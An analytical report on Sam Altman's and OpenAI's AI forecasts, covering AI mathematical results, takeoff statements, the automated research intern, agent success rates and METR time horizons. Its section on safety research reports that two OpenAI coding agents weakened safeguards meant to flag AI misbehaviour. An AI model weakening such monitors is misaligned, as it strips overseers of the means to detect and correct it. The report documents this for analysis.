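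It still seems fair to call this a novel insight. Mathematicians often make discoveries by applying old tools where nobody thought to use them, and nobody had done so here in 80 years. The ability was also not unique to OpenAI's model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration, without internet access. Its developers chose the problem after OpenAI's success, so they knew it was worth a long attempt.

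In July, the AI model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites reporting on it alongside the unit distance result. In September, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman had not expected this so soon.

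These results support Altman's June 2025 forecast and suggest that OpenAI's later one was much too cautious. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". The unit distance result came six and a half months later. OpenAI had admitted that it could be wrong, but in May it described the progress as "not unexpected", which is hard to reconcile with its forecast. The company knew more than almost anyone about its unreleased models and still underestimated what they would do within a year. All three results are in mathematics, though, where proofs don't require laboratory experiments.

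### Robots in 2027

The robot prediction has another year to come true, and its wording makes it easy to satisfy. Industrial robots have welded cars since the 1960s, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so "robots that can do tasks in the real world" arguably existed before Altman wrote the essay. He presumably meant robots that can do varied work in places not set up for them. Companies had begun testing humanoid robots in factories and warehouses by 2025, but a trial in one warehouse falls far short of showing that a robot is generally useful.

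A commenter on Mowshowitz's post offered a better test, which is whether you can call a plumber and have five drones turn up with a plumbing snake and fix the problem in under half an hour. Even robots that passed this test would be far from running mines and chip factories, so the prediction could come true in 2027 without the loop Altman describes, in which robots build more robots.

### What Altman has said about speed

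Altman's statements since 2024 seem to swing back and forth, partly because they are about different things.

| Date | Altman's words | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | When superintelligence arrives |
| January 2025 | Fast takeoff "more possible than I thought" | Speed of takeoff |
| June 2025 | "the takeoff has started" | Start of takeoff |
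| February 2026 | "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" | Speed of takeoff |
| July 2026 | "in the singularity" | Unclear |
| August 2026 | "too ambitious on timelines" | How fast business changes |

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 just under 14. Counted from the essay's publication, that range runs from March 2030 to June 2038. A year later, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025). He did not say in either statement how fast a takeoff would be.

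The January 2025 remark probably comes from an episode of Adam Grant's podcast Re:Thinking, which Fortune (2025) dates to 6 January. Altman said he now saw a fast takeoff as more possible, but by "fast" he meant a small number of years rather than a decade. Bostrom would call a takeoff of that length moderate, and Christiano might call it slow, depending on what happened to the economy beforehand. When *The Gentle Singularity* appeared five months later, Fortune (2025) placed Altman in the slow, or at least "slowish", camp. He could have had the same future in mind both times. If the first AGI arrived in 2026 and superintelligence in 2029, the takeoff would be fast by his January standard but could still feel gradual to people living through it.

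By February 2026, Altman sounded more worried. He was speaking at Express Adda, a public interview in New Delhi held alongside India's AI Impact Summit, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). The Decoder reported that he said OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its research, and that he called the faster takeoff "stressful and anxiety-inducing". This looks like a real change of mind, because he compared his view with his earlier one and gave a reason. The anxiety also makes sense for someone who had wanted a slow takeoff. But he has never said how many months or years he originally expected, so nobody can tell how far his view has moved.

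In a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was now in the moment it used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way" (Zahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). He had already said a year earlier that humanity was "past the event horizon", so this remark hardly changed his position.

Others use "singularity" more strictly. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Altman's gradual singularity with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil described an unmistakable break and expected humans and computers to merge around 2045. One commentator in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* accepted that a "gentler singularity" might be under way but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle. Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected the claim altogether in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, and The Week quotes their objection that there is "no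 single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

Altman came to expect faster AI progress but slower economic change. On 26 May 2026, six days after OpenAI announced the unit distance result, he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small, 2026) relayed the remark from Reuters. In the August interview with Senra, he said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him admitting he was wrong about the speed.

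When Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", he was talking about how slowly companies and customers change their habits, not about short timelines in general. He thought this would make the transition "smoother and slower". The Next Web noted that he didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought were wrong. He was still impressed by the technology, and said in September that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*.

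## The automated research intern and researcher: targets, definitions and results so far

In a livestream with Pachocki on 28 October 2025, four months after *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman said OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pachocki explained that the researcher would be a program, "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

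Altman presented the dates as goals. He called the September date plausible, and he wrote on X the same day that OpenAI might fail completely. But The Information described the dates as Pachocki's "very specific prediction", which is understandable, since a chief scientist who names a month presumably expects something to happen around then.

### What counts as an intern

OpenAI's descriptions of both systems have changed since then, at least as other people reported them.

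| Date | Research intern | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significantly speeds up human research | Runs independent research projects |
| March 2026 (secondhand) | Solves specific research problems from start to finish by itself | Many agents making discoveries without human intervention |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

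The October row is based on The Decoder's account of Pachocki's roadmap. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, also took the 2028 system to mean AI that does original research from start to finish.

In March 2026, Pachocki discussed the plan with MIT Technology Review. The table uses a paraphrase from a blog post published that month by the technology company S5 Labs, *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026). According to another post, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, the intern would run experiments, analyse data and make small discoveries autonomously. Either post may have exaggerated the independence OpenAI had in mind. If neither did, the intern OpenAI announced in September was less ambitious than the one it had planned in March. OpenAI also seems to have added supervision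 to its plan for the 2028 researcher.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a pass mark in advance, such as a list of tasks and the share that the intern had to complete. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company graded itself. Even in September, OpenAI didn't say which of its measurements it had used to decide that it had met its target.

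### The September evidence

The most quoted figure in the September report is that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. This measures how long the agents ran, although Fortune (2026) described it as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculated that 3.1 eight-hour workdays is 24.8 hours, so a researcher who kept five agents running for five hours would slightly exceed the average. The figure would be the same if the agents made no progress in those hours. It doesn't limit how much they could have produced either, because an agent may sometimes do in an hour what takes a person a day.

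The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges outside customers. It also counted everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures show that agents had become part of ordinary work, but a company that sells agents and gives them to its own staff will see heavy use even if the agents are only moderately helpful.

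The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its computing capacity had also grown. By November the increase had apparently slowed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), on LessWrong, read OpenAI's newer charts as showing that agent use had risen about 900 percent since July while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If chips limit how many experiments people can run, extra agents can help only by making each experiment better.

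A more convincing sign of automation is that researchers began asking their colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours to fix problems with experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel where people answer them. Agents seem to have taken over some of this work, though it is a narrow kind of work.

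OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The intern is supposed to work under human direction, so this doesn't disqualify it, but it does mean that somebody had to monitor its work.

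### "A few days" and the November update

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
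| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress for seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate improvements in the models. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may have learned which tasks to avoid giving them, which would exaggerate it.

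A task of a few days takes at least 16 working hours, well beyond the tasks in both rows. We can roughly estimate the success rate at that length by assuming that the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time a task doubles in length. We also assume that the shorter tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six. In October, the odds were 0.85 to 1 at three hours and 0.54 to 1 at six, a fall of about 37 percent. After three doublings, from three hours to 24 (three working days), the odds would be about 0.21 to 1, or a success rate of about 18 percent without help.

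The real rate could be quite different, because this estimate extrapolates a long way from two data points. OpenAI's claim to have an intern can still be true, since its definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. An assistant that finished one in five three-day jobs without help could even be useful, if someone could spot the failures quickly.

Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

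### METR's tests and Naam's objection

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, is the best-known source of task horizons. It gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original chart, this horizon doubled about every four months for the leading models. The estimates become very uncertain for long tasks. The newsletter Natural 20 reported an estimate of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper bound of 98 hours.

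In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results from tests that included longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed these findings from MIT Technology Review, along with a comment from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks.

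Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks benchmark horizons have badly misled people. He had already argued against an imminent runaway in a September guest post, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), written after OpenAI's November report, compares the report's data on real work with extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam estimated the extrapolated horizons using ECI, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the same models at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times his estimate for OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes.

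Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the largest systematic error it considered in the human completion times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

Naam's post lists three objections from critics: ECI may not be the right measure for the conversion, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some real tasks are impossible, which matters a lot at a high threshold. If no one can complete 15 percent of requests, an agent must succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

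The choice of 80 percent also affects how fast progress looks. The assumption behind the three-day estimate gives these horizons from OpenAI's published success rates:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 54 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon barely moves, which agrees with Naam. But the 50 percent horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's four. The 80 percent figures are also less reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, a small change in success rate could move a horizon in that range a lot.

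Naam seems right that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do alone in real research. His argument that progress is slow is less convincing. The 80 percent threshold still matters more for automation, because an agent that fails half the time needs a person to check everything it does.

### How much faster is the research?

Neither running time nor success rates measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole. OpenAI came closest by asking researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, a gain of about two thirds. The compute answer implies a gain of about 40 percent. But the question was hypothetical, and people who like their tools may overrate them.

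In October, Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the rate of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Grendel1209 thought OpenAI's data counted against the finding, since OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's and its data should have shown a similar gain. OpenAI's survey answers are only a little below a doubling, though, so the two companies' experiences may not be so different. OpenAI's numbers are public, but they haven't had an outside check.

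### What the 2028 researcher needs

The most important ability the intern lacks is choosing what to work on. OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. Measuring by text exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI confirms that its staff still choose the priorities and which ideas to pursue, and that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems.

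Training a model to choose research directions well is hard. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer quickly, as it can with code and mathematics. A research direction may take months to pay off, and when it fails, nobody knows for certain whether the idea or the execution was at fault. AI's mathematical results this year don't settle whether models can learn to choose well, because a proof can be checked as soon as somebody writes it.

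The 2028 researcher also has to be much more reliable. Suppose a small project consists of ten tasks of two to four hours each, and an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all ten without help is about one in 2,400 (0.46^10). If it had a 95 percent chance on each task, that would rise to 60 percent. Agents can improve these odds by noticing their failures and trying again, but that requires judging their own work, and an agent that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one will have trouble knowing when to retry.

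### Safety research by AI

OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will help solve alignment, but it concedes in its September report that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume safety will keep pace with capability. In November 2025, it had raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study systems as they got close to improving themselves. It made its first pauses in training the following summer.

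According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An automated safety researcher would presumably work on such safeguards all the time, so it could help with alignment only if people could trust it with them. For now, OpenAI is putting more people on safety and alignment. Its measure of staff contributions to this work rose 77 percent between January and September, partly through new hires and partly through transfers after the Hugging Face attack.

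### Outside forecasts for automated research

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027, six months before OpenAI's target. Such a researcher would also be more capable than anything OpenAI has promised for 2028. September 2027 is less than a year away, and an agent that needs help with most half-day tasks looks some way behind that schedule, unless the laboratories have much better systems than they have described.

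A later forecast gives 2032 as the median date for the automation of 99 percent of AI research and development tasks. Natural 20 presented this as METR's own projection, but METR (2026) attributed the model to one of its researchers and described it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. The two forecasts therefore share some assumptions, so the five-year difference between them probably understates how much informed people disagree.

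The 2032 forecast is also about much more automation than OpenAI's target requires. Automating 99 percent of the work could make research up to 100 times as fast, whereas a system that completes larger projects under supervision might make it only a few times as fast. OpenAI could therefore have an automated researcher, by its own definition, in March 2028, and the 2032 forecast could still be right.
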